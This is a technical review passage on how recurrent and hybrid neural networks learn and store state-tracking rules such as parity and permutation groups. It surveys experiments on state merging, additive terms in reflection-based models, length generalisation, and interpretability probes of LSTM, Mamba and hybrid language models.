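A network trained on short strings can lower its training loss equally well by memorising the answers or by learning a two-state automaton, so the loss doesn't directly favour the solution that also works on long strings. To find out why a network learns one or the other, researchers record its hidden states throughout training, or change one part of the architecture and retrain.

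### From a tree of states to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe trained their 100-unit ReLU network on the parity task, using every string of up to ten symbols. They started from small random weights and used plain gradient descent without regularization. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton, counting two hidden vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

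At first the automaton had few states, because small weights map most histories to nearly the same hidden state. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to a state that already existed, and the error fell at all tested lengths at once. The network stayed accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

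The average distance between hidden states never decreased during training, so the merging was not a side effect of the whole hidden space shrinking. Merrill and Tsilivis saw similar compression in networks they kept training on the Tomita grammars after the networks reached perfect accuracy.

### Why nearby states merge

Suppose two histories should produce the same output, and the network already produces it after the first but not after the second. The output is a continuous function of the hidden state, so moving the second history's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct one. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by bringing the two hidden states together.

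It can also lower the loss by making the output less sensitive to the difference between them. Van Rossem and Saxe's model of learning shows which happens. Let D be the squared distance between the two hidden states. Let S be the squared distance between the resulting outputs divided by D, averaged over the continuations in the training data. If the two histories have the same correct output after every continuation, D and S fall in a fixed proportion:

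change in D = k × change in S, where k = N τ_y / τ_h

N is the number of continuations, and τ_y and τ_h measure how slowly the output function and the hidden states change. Learning stops when D or S reaches zero. If S gets there first, the hidden states stay apart and the network ignores the difference. If D gets there first, they merge. The merger condition is therefore

D₀ < k S₀

where D₀ and S₀ are the starting values. For example, let D₀ = 0.04, S₀ = 1 and k = 0.01 N. With one continuation, S reaches zero when D has fallen only to 0.03. With ten continuations, D reaches zero while S is still 0.6, so the states merge. If the correct outputs differ after any continuation in the training data, the final distance is always above zero.

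With small initial weights, each update shrinks the distance between hidden states by some factor G below 1. D₀ is then roughly proportional to G^m, where m is the length of the shorter history, and S₀ to G^n, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. The condition becomes

C < N G^(n−m)

with a constant C that depends on the architecture. More data, smaller initial weights and longer histories all make merging more likely.

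The model assumes that each hidden state can move freely, although all of them depend on the same weights. This simple form also can't explain the tree, because it only allows the hidden states of two equivalent histories to get closer. Van Rossem and Saxe extended the model to account for history length. A longer history passes through the recurrent weights more often, so its hidden state moves faster during training, and two states can move apart before they merge. In the trained network, this happened more often when the two histories differed more in length.

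### Redundant states and a sharp threshold

All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output. For parity, this means that both histories had an odd number of ones or both had an even number. The training strings form about a million pairs with matching parity, so if the count comes from a single network, only about a tenth of the pairs that could have merged did.

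Short histories mostly stayed separate, as the condition predicts. Some longer ones did too, perhaps because their hidden states never came close together. The final automaton had far more than two states, but a standard minimization algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. Two correct networks may keep different redundant states.

Van Rossem and Saxe then varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from about 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. Training loss therefore could not be used to tell which networks had merged their states. The same pattern appeared with tanh units and on random automata with up to seven states.

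### Deleting one term from a reflection-based model

These networks had nonlinear updates, which can correct small errors in the hidden state. An affine update cannot do so along the directions that separate a rule's states, so the source of the errors matters more. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, tested one possible source, the additive input term b, in a model based on DeltaProduct:

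h_t = R_n(x_t) ⋯ R_1(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t)

Each R is a reflection whose direction depends on the token. The reflections can express all the rules in the study without b, so a solution still exists after b is deleted, even though the deletion changes what training finds.

Howe trained the models on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 512. The 202 runs included some reference models. After every symbol, the models had to report the position of one chosen object. On S5, this task has five possible answers and needs five states instead of 120, although the inputs still generate all 120 permutations.

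The table gives the median accuracy at position 512 over five random seeds. Each model uses the smallest number of reflections that could fit the rule. The last two columns come from models trained with the additive term, which was then set to zero without further training. A seed counts as restored if its accuracy at position 512 rose above 0.9.

| Rule | Reflections per token | With the term | Without the term | Term zeroed after training | Seeds restored |
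|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| S4 | 3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4 of 5 |
| A5 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |
| S5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 of 5 |
| Addition modulo 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 |

Every model type in the table had a median accuracy of 1.00 at position 32, but by position 512 the models with the term were close to chance. On the first four rules, zeroing the term restored accuracy in 18 of 20 seeds.

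Before the main runs, Howe predicted in writing that the models relied on the additive term to fit the training strings, so zeroing it would ruin their accuracy even at position 32. But all 49 models that had fitted the training length kept their accuracy, and Howe withdrew the explanation.

A model can contain a rule even if its long-run behaviour doesn't show it. One example is the parity model in "How a discrete state persists in a continuous vector, and how it drifts", which drifted by 0.004 per step. If an additive term caused that drift, setting the term to zero would let the same model hold −1 indefinitely.

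### Training away from an exact solution

Howe also started training from hand-built exact solutions for parity and S5, with the additive term at zero. During training, the term's size grew to 0.41 on parity and 0.77 on S5, and accuracy at position 512 fell from 1.00 to 0.50 and 0.23, respectively. Setting the term back to zero restored accuracy, and models trained without it stayed at 1.00. The term can therefore harm models that start from a correct solution, as well as those that start from random weights.

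Howe suggests that the loss function is responsible. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as a model gives its correct answers higher scores. The additive term, unlike reflections, can lengthen the hidden state, which can raise these scores. This explanation is incomplete, because larger output weights would raise the scores too.

Shakerinava and colleagues trained complex diagonal models on S3 and found that starting near a solution had the opposite effect. They concluded that the solution lies in a region of weight space that attracts nearby weights, although Howe cites their work as evidence that training remains difficult even from such a start. Their model also had an additive term, so this term does not always move training away from the solution.

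### The minimum number of reflections

A product of n reflections can change at most n independent directions. For a permutation matrix P, the number needed is

reflection length = rank(I − P)

The reflection length of a permutation is 1 for a swap of two objects, 3 for a cycle of four and 4 for a cycle of five. A model must be able to produce each of its input permutations, so it needs at least as many reflections as the greatest reflection length among them. The S5 task used a swap and a cycle of five, so it needs at least four reflections. At position 32, models without the additive term reached 0.27 with three reflections and 1.00 with four.

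For S5, this minimum holds for every faithful matrix representation (one that gives different permutations different matrices), but for S4 it depends on which one the model uses. Siems and colleagues had found that DeltaProduct could track S4 with two reflections per token by using the rotations of a cube, but Howe's models could not even fit the training strings with two.

Howe attributes the difference to the form of the answer. In the cube representation, the four objects correspond to the cube's four long diagonals. A rotation that turns a diagonal end for end leaves it the same diagonal but changes its vector from v to −v. A linear readout gives these two vectors opposite scores, so it cannot identify the object in both cases. Siems and colleagues asked for the whole group element instead of one object's position, and the compact code works for that. The number of reflections therefore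 cannot be predicted from the group alone.

### Modulo 3 and other limits

Addition modulo 3 is the exception in Howe's results. Removing the additive term did not help. With four reflections per token, the median accuracy at position 512 was 0.00, worse than guessing, although some seeds reached 1.00.

Two reflections can produce a rotation by any angle, so the architecture does not fix the angle at exactly 120°. An error of 0.2° per count would add up to 60°, halfway to the next answer, after 300 counts. A single reflection does not have this problem, because applying it twice always restores the original vector.

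That cannot be the whole explanation, because cycles of three and five also involve rotations and the A5 models stayed exact. The A5 task also has no swaps, which counts against Howe's earlier suspicion that a swap among the inputs kept a solution in place. Howe leaves the question open, noting only that addition modulo 3 is commutative, while the rules that stayed exact, apart from parity, impose constraints between operations that do not commute.

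Zeroing the additive term was also less reliable when a model had more reflections than it needed. On the parity task, with two or four reflections, it restored only one or two of five seeds. Howe thinks the spare reflections had adapted to the term.

Other affine models track rules well with an additive term. PD-SSM does so on S5, and several relatives of DeltaNet tracked parity to length 1,000 in Chung and colleagues' tests. Those tests reported the best of many runs, whereas Howe reported medians at one learning rate, so their scores are not directly comparable.

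The term is useful when an input reveals the rule's entire state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that the model can then multiply the old hidden state by zero and add the vector for the revealed state, which erases any earlier error.

### Purely multiplicative updates

Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already argued for removing additive terms. Their update is

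h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1}

where every entry of A is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Doubling the hidden state at one step doubles it at every later step and leaves its direction unchanged. The experimenters can therefore rescale the hidden state whenever it grows or shrinks too much, without affecting a readout that depends only on direction. With an additive term, rescaling would change the balance between the old state and the new input.

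The models were trained on strings of 2 to 10 symbols and tested on strings of 500. The model with unrestricted matrices was perfect on modular addition and on random automata with up to 50 states. Mamba models with one, two and four layers scored at most 0.02 on modular addition, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the unrestricted model's matrices need about 16.8 million parameters with 256 hidden units and 256 input coordinates.

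Additive terms did not harm this unrestricted model on any task, but they did harm a smaller model that rotates pairs of coordinates. On modular addition, the smaller model scored at least 0.98 for five moduli without additive terms and at most 0.03 with them. Removing the terms was not always enough. In the paper's main comparison, a rotation model without them scored 0.00 on addition modulo 3 and 0.66 on addition modulo 10.

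Ebrahimi and Memisevic left a network's recurrent weights random and trained only the readout. The network multiplied each coordinate of its hidden state by one random number when the input was 0 and by another when it was 1. After training on as few as two strings, it computed parity perfectly at length 400. With an additive term that depended on the input, it scored at most 0.07.

This works because some coordinates will by chance have a positive factor for 0 and a negative one for 1, so their signs track parity before any training. A probe might therefore do as well on the untrained network as on a trained one, and researchers using the untrained network as the usual control could wrongly conclude that the trained network had no usable parity state.

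### Hidden states that training never visits

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer a different explanation for failure on long inputs. Training usually starts every sequence from a hidden state of zero, so it covers only the hidden states a model can reach within the training length. On longer inputs, the model may reach states unlike any of these. In a small Mamba-2 language model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of the hidden state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

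If unfamiliar states are the problem, starting some training sequences from later-looking states should help. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state on pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 100 extra training steps each, and tested the models on 32,000 tokens of text:

| Starting hidden state | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters; failure in larger models |
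| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million; failure at 1.3 billion |
| Final state from a different sequence | Success at every size |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Success at every size |

Realistic starting states worked best, even when they came from unrelated text. Training with them for 500 extra steps extended the models' range from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The repaired models had larger hidden states at almost every position, so the size of the hidden state alone did not cause the failure.

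Most of these tests used text, where a model can predict well without remembering the past exactly. The closest thing to a formal task was copying strings three times as long as those in training. Starting the model from other sequences' final states raised accuracy on this task from 0.27 to 0.47, which is a clear improvement but still far below what a rule that works at every length would achieve.

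Howe argues that the runs from exact solutions rule out this explanation for reflection-based models, because those models started with a known set of hidden states and still lost the solution. This shows that unvisited states did not start the problem. But once the additive term grows, long strings lead to hidden states that 32-symbol training never reaches, where the training loss does not penalise errors, so both accounts can be true. Howe did not test whether realistic starting states would stop the term from growing.

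Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, also dispute that training length alone decides the outcome. They studied a linear network that applies the same matrix at every step and has enough hidden units to fit its training data perfectly. All the solutions that fit perfectly respond identically to an input over the length of the training sequences, but their later responses can differ by any amount. Large learning rates led to solutions that did worse on longer sequences. The network cannot compute parity because its matrix does not depend on the token, so the result is only indirect evidence about formal rules.

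### Looking for a rule behind the failure

A model can fail on long strings even when its weights contain the rule, so behavioural tests alone can miss it. In Howe's S5 models, accuracy at position 512 was no better than guessing, yet the reflections already followed the rule closely enough to give almost perfect answers without the additive term.

Success on S5 is better evidence of learning than success on parity, because a random recurrence can contain a parity code by chance, while reproducing a cycle of five requires four suitably aligned reflections. The finding concerns only one part of the model. The complete model does not follow the rule at length 512, so an automaton extracted from the reflections alone would misdescribe its behaviour there.

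If zeroing the term does not restore accuracy, the result is largely inconclusive, because the remaining weights may have adapted to the term. The test is also of limited use in a language model, where the additive term carries each token's content into memory. A standard Mamba layer starts with a hidden state of zero, so without that term the state would stay at zero.

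## Evidence from models trained on natural language and code

Nobody chooses a formal rule for an ordinary language model to learn. Researchers can still test such a model on narrow kinds of text in which an exact rule determines the right continuation, and then ask where the model keeps the rule's state. Many studies of recurrent language models instead describe regularities, such as a strong response to line breaks. In those cases no automaton specifies what the hidden state should be. The behaviours in this section divide as follows:

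| Behaviour | Exact rule? | What a correct model must store |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | Yes, in template sentences | Whether the subject is singular or plural |
| Naming the person who receives something | Yes, in template sentences | Which names have appeared once and which twice |
| Following variables that swap values in code | Yes | The current arrangement of the values |
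| Looking up a value in a list of pairs | Yes | The pairs, and then the key in the question |
| Answering in a requested language or persona | No, a classifier or another model judges the style | Nothing exact |
| Responding to line breaks, predicting food words, doing better on benchmarks | No | Nothing exact |

### Grammatical number in an LSTM

An English verb agrees with its subject even if another noun comes between them, as in "the girl near the trucks waves". To follow this rule, a model needs to store one bit, which records whether the subject is singular or plural. It must write the bit at the subject, keep it unchanged through any other nouns, and read it at the verb. This is a flip-flop, except that the model must also work out which noun is the subject.

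Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Only two units had a large and consistent effect, unit 988 for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones. These are the results for sentences like the one above:

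| Subject, then intervening noun | Intact network | Unit 988 set to zero | Unit 776 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |

In both units, the input gate opens to store the subject's number and then nearly closes, so a later noun such as "trucks" cannot overwrite the number of "girl". The forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb, which preserves the stored value.

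To find out what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts how many grammatical phrases are open at each word. One unit it relied on, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its activity drops immediately afterwards. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they hold their values while it is active. A Mamba layer could not do this by itself because its gates can't depend on its own previous hidden state, so the equivalent of unit 1150 would have to be in an earlier layer.

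Ten other units, the short-range units, also encode number, but they follow the most recent noun and switch to plural at "trucks". The two long-range units nearly always encode the right number, even when the network predicts the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that interference from the short-range units causes these errors.

This evidence is unusually detailed because the ablations, gate values and weights all support the same account. However, the experimenters only set units to zero, a value neither unit normally holds between subject and verb. Copying the units' values from a plural sentence into a singular one would have tested the overwriting condition. They also left agreement across relative clauses out of the accuracy tests, which therefore never required the network to remember two subjects at once.

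### Names in a pretrained Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested Mamba-370m on a version of the name-prediction task with three people. After "Ann, Bob and Cal went to the shop. Cal and Ann gave a ring to", the answer is Bob, the only name that appears once. The model has 48 layers, numbered from 0, and gets about 96% of these prompts right.

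Several experiments suggested that layer 39 was important. In one, the researchers fed every layer's convolution the activations from a prompt with a different name, so that no layer could move the correct information between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, each time choosing the most helpful one, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, while layer 0 was missing from 82% of them.

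The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one token forward before the recurrence stores it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso showed this by intervening separately on each part of the convolution. The part that reads the previous token was the one that mattered, at the position just after a name. In the example, Bob enters the hidden state through the vector at "and". Short convolutions had a similar role in the recall experiments in "Intervening on hidden states to test whether they are used", but the reason for the shift here is unknown.

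The researchers then tried to change the stored name. For each name, they averaged the vectors that enter the recurrence one token after it. Subtracting Bob's average and adding Dan's made the model prefer Dan in more than 95% of cases. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they did not work well in place of the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. The vectors therefore seem to distinguish a first mention from a repeat. The convolution covers too few tokens to make this distinction, so an earlier layer must contribute.

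Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39 stores names linearly. The edit supports this, but it changes the input to the recurrence, which also sets the gates, so it doesn't isolate how the hidden state encodes names. They also replaced the hidden state with one from runs with a different name. This affected the answer when done anywhere from one token after the name to the end of the prompt, which shows that the recurrence carries the name forward. They had not yet explained how the model rules out the two repeated names, the central step of the rule.

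### Variable swaps in Python

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* is the closest match to the formal experiments. It turns the composition of S5 permutations into Python sessions in which each command rearranges the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of them. The model is trained only to predict the next token, as language models are, so it gets a direct signal about the state only when something is printed.

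The researchers trained models with 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with its extended range learned the rule with all five random seeds and stayed accurate on longer sessions, while the original DeltaNet and a transformer did not learn it reliably. A pretrained transformer fine-tuned on similar sessions lost accuracy quickly as print statements became rarer.

Head 3 of layer 12 in the successful DeltaNet was the only head that consistently set β_t to 2, the value that makes the update a reflection. Its keys also varied along far fewer directions than those of any other head. To test its role, the researchers gradually reduced the range of β_t in one head of the layer at a time until reflections were impossible. Accuracy fell only when they did this to head 3.

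This agrees with the theory, which requires some head to use negative eigenvalues. But a cycle of five objects needs four reflections, and this head produces only one per token. A likely explanation is that a Python command has several tokens, so the head can spread the reflections over them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't decode the arrangement from the head's state or substitute a different one, so we know that the head is necessary but not exactly how it encodes the arrangement.

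Real code is harder because the text doesn't always show which operations ran. If a program swaps two variables when a random number is below 0.5, a reader can at best keep a probability for each arrangement. Every print statement rules out some arrangements, and the remaining probabilities then need rescaling to add up to 1. With a linear recurrence, the decoder has to do this rescaling, as with the beliefs in "Decoding the rule's state from hidden activations".

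A program might have three possible states. At each step, if it is in state 2 or 3, it moves to state 1 with probability one half, and a print statement then shows that it is not in state 1.

| Event | Numbers in the linear recurrence | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Random move | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| "Not state 1" | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
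| Random move | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| "Not state 1" | 0, 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

The ratios stay correct, but the numbers halve in every cycle. After about 150 cycles they are too small to represent in the usual 32-bit format. The additive term can't restore them, because it depends only on the current token, while the right correction depends on the current probabilities.

A more compact code stores the probability that each variable holds each value. A print statement can then write a 1 directly into the table, which repairs that entry. But the entry for the third variable halves each time the program makes a random swap of the second and third variables and then prints only the second, showing that it holds its original value. Printing all the variables would reset the state and avoid the problem. The paper constructs these sequences for two natural codes, so they don't prove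 that every linear recurrence must fail, and it doesn't measure how often real programs produce them.

### One signature, several sets of heads

The single head in the DeltaNet experiment was easy to identify, but Jiang and Zhang (2026) found a case in Mamba-2 where the same kind of search gives several answers (*A Circuit, Not The Circuit*). They studied the state sink, their term for the tendency of Mamba's step size Δ_t to be especially large at boundary tokens, such as a line break or the marker that opens a text. Mamba-2 groups the channels of a layer into heads, and all the channels in a head share one Δ_t.

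Jiang and Zhang's probe labels a head a specialist if its Δ_t rises sharply on the opening marker but not on the other token classes they tested. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads qualify. They compared these heads (set A) with the 254 heads that respond most strongly (set B). The two sets share only 13 heads. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss, in nats, rises when each set is switched off, compared with switching off random sets of the same size. An increase of 1 nat means the model typically gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability.

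| Parameters and tokens predicted | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, first eight tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, first eight tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B always matters at least as much as A, so the heads the probe found are not the only important ones. The shared heads explain some of this, since B has no clear effect without them in the third row. But in the last row, both sets still matter without them.

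Similar responses did not guarantee a similar function either. Many heads respond to both the opening marker and line breaks in nearly parallel ways, but switching these heads off did not reproduce the specialists' pattern of effects. The signal that the probe reads also had little influence. Removing the token-dependent part of Δ_t changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

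The specialist heads are still important. The model passed all 30 trials of a task that requires finding a fact in 1,024 tokens of text, but failed all 30 without these heads. Removing equally active non-specialist heads left its performance intact. In the original Mamba, however, the equivalent control also destroyed performance.

No exact rule defines the state sink, and Jiang and Zhang postponed their planned tests on parity, brackets and S3. Their suggested check would also work for formal rules. It locates components with two kinds of probe, then ablates those found only by the first and those found only by the second. If both groups matter, neither probe found the whole circuit.

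### Findings with no rule to compare

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) identified layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M as a bottleneck, where they think diverse information passes through a small set of parameters. They multiplied selected activations in that layer by 2 or 5 and made similar changes in other models, which improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

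The diagnosis is less certain than the improvement. The method amplified most of the layer, 590 of its 768 dimensions. In a comparison of different layers on one benchmark, IFEval, amplification at layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as the unmodified model, and the other layers tested did worse. The researchers also trained a redesigned model that did better on long texts, but it combined seven changes that they did not test separately. None of these benchmarks defines what state the layer should hold.

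*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* describes a smaller experiment on a four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories. It uses a transcoder, a wide network that learns to imitate a whole Mamba block while activating only a few of its own units at a time. The aim is for each unit to have a recognisable meaning. One unit became active when "I'm so" followed a sentence about eating toast, and the model predicted "hungry". Activating the unit without the toast sentence changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry".

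That intervention shows that the unit affects the output. The rest of the circuit traces the unit back to the word "eat" through one channel of the first layer, but this path was calculated and not tested by intervention. The calculation assumes that the convolution only rescales each token's vector. In Mamba-370m, a convolution moved names to the next token, so the calculation could trace the unit to the wrong word.

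In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct passages of 4 to 256 tokens from the hidden state of a Mamba model with fixed weights. The reconstructions lost more information about numbers, mathematical variables, names of organisations and dialects other than Standard American English. The tokens lost most often tended to be rarer in Mamba's training data.

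A model can forget most of its input and still follow a rule, as a perfect parity model does by keeping only one bit. Forgetting is a problem for a rule when the model merges histories that are not equivalent under that rule. Reconstruction errors can't show whether this has happened, but they can help identify likely failures, because a model that loses numbers and variables may have trouble following a program.

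### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. The two kinds usually alternate, according to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), although some models combine them within a layer. These hybrid models therefore have two memories, the recurrent state and the attention layers' cache of past tokens. A rule's state could be in either or split between them. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests whether retrieval depends only on the attention layers.

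*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests the attention cache and the recurrent state separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. The experimenters gave the models a context, such as a small dictionary, then erased one of the two memories before asking the question. On exact lookups, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the cache and scored zero with only the recurrent state.

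Instructions about style gave the opposite result. A model with just its recurrent state usually followed an instruction to answer only in French. With just the cache, it could name French as the requested language but answered in English. The recurrent state also retained a vague record of the input. After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model without the cache wrongly answered that the list had included "sleep".

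Erasing one memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so some of the failures could be side effects. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested in the second.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrence plays a part in exact lookup. Their prompts listed eight key-value pairs, followed by a query for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 was the first attention layer to retrieve the answer, and the three recurrent layers just before it supplied the information that determined which entry it retrieved.

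The researchers ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, stopping one token before the end, and copied the recurrent states of those three layers from one run to the other. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the run that supplied the states. Copying the states of two other groups of recurrent layers had no effect, and neither did replacing the input to the three layers while leaving their states unchanged. This is direct evidence from overwriting a recurrent state in a pretrained language model on a task with an exact answer.

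The two studies are compatible because they tested different parts of the rule's state. Afendulev and colleagues erased a memory before the model read the question, so the recurrent state could still take in the key afterwards. The pairs are in the cache, and by the end of the prompt the key is in the recurrent state. A state map based on only one of the two memories would omit either the pairs or the key, and the rule requires both.

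Removing the three layers' recurrent computation would have hidden their role, because the model still answered every question correctly. Layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers made up for the loss. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying the outputs of any single group of recurrent layers did not redirect the answer, but copying the outputs of several groups together did so in 98% of cases.

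Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions where the model must work out the key for itself. From "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", it has to find Alice before it can find the ball. They copied the vector for the final token into a second story, arranged so that three explanations predicted three different places:

- If the vector carried the finished answer, the model would name Alice's location in the first story.
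- If it carried the key, the model would name Alice's location in the second story.
- If it carried a position in the list, the model would name whatever place was in that position in the second story.

Before the attention layer that does most of the retrieval, the vector mainly carried the key. In one test of the hybrid Nemotron-H, the place that matched the key ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases. This fell to 39% (chance is 14%) when the key and the list position pointed to different places, so the vector also contained some information about position. Across four hybrids, recurrent layers helped carry the key forward, and attention layers were mainly responsible for turning it into an answer.

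Recurrent layers also did some of the retrieval in four of the seven hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested. In those four, writing a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. The other three showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference.

These three studies of hybrids tested lookups and instructions, which mostly require the model to preserve what it read, but not rules such as S5, where every new symbol changes the state. In a session of variable swaps, a hybrid could update the arrangement in its recurrent state, or keep the commands in its cache and work out the arrangement when it reaches a print statement. Combining the cache from one session with the recurrent state from another could help distinguish these two methods, if the sessions have the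 same length but end in different arrangements.
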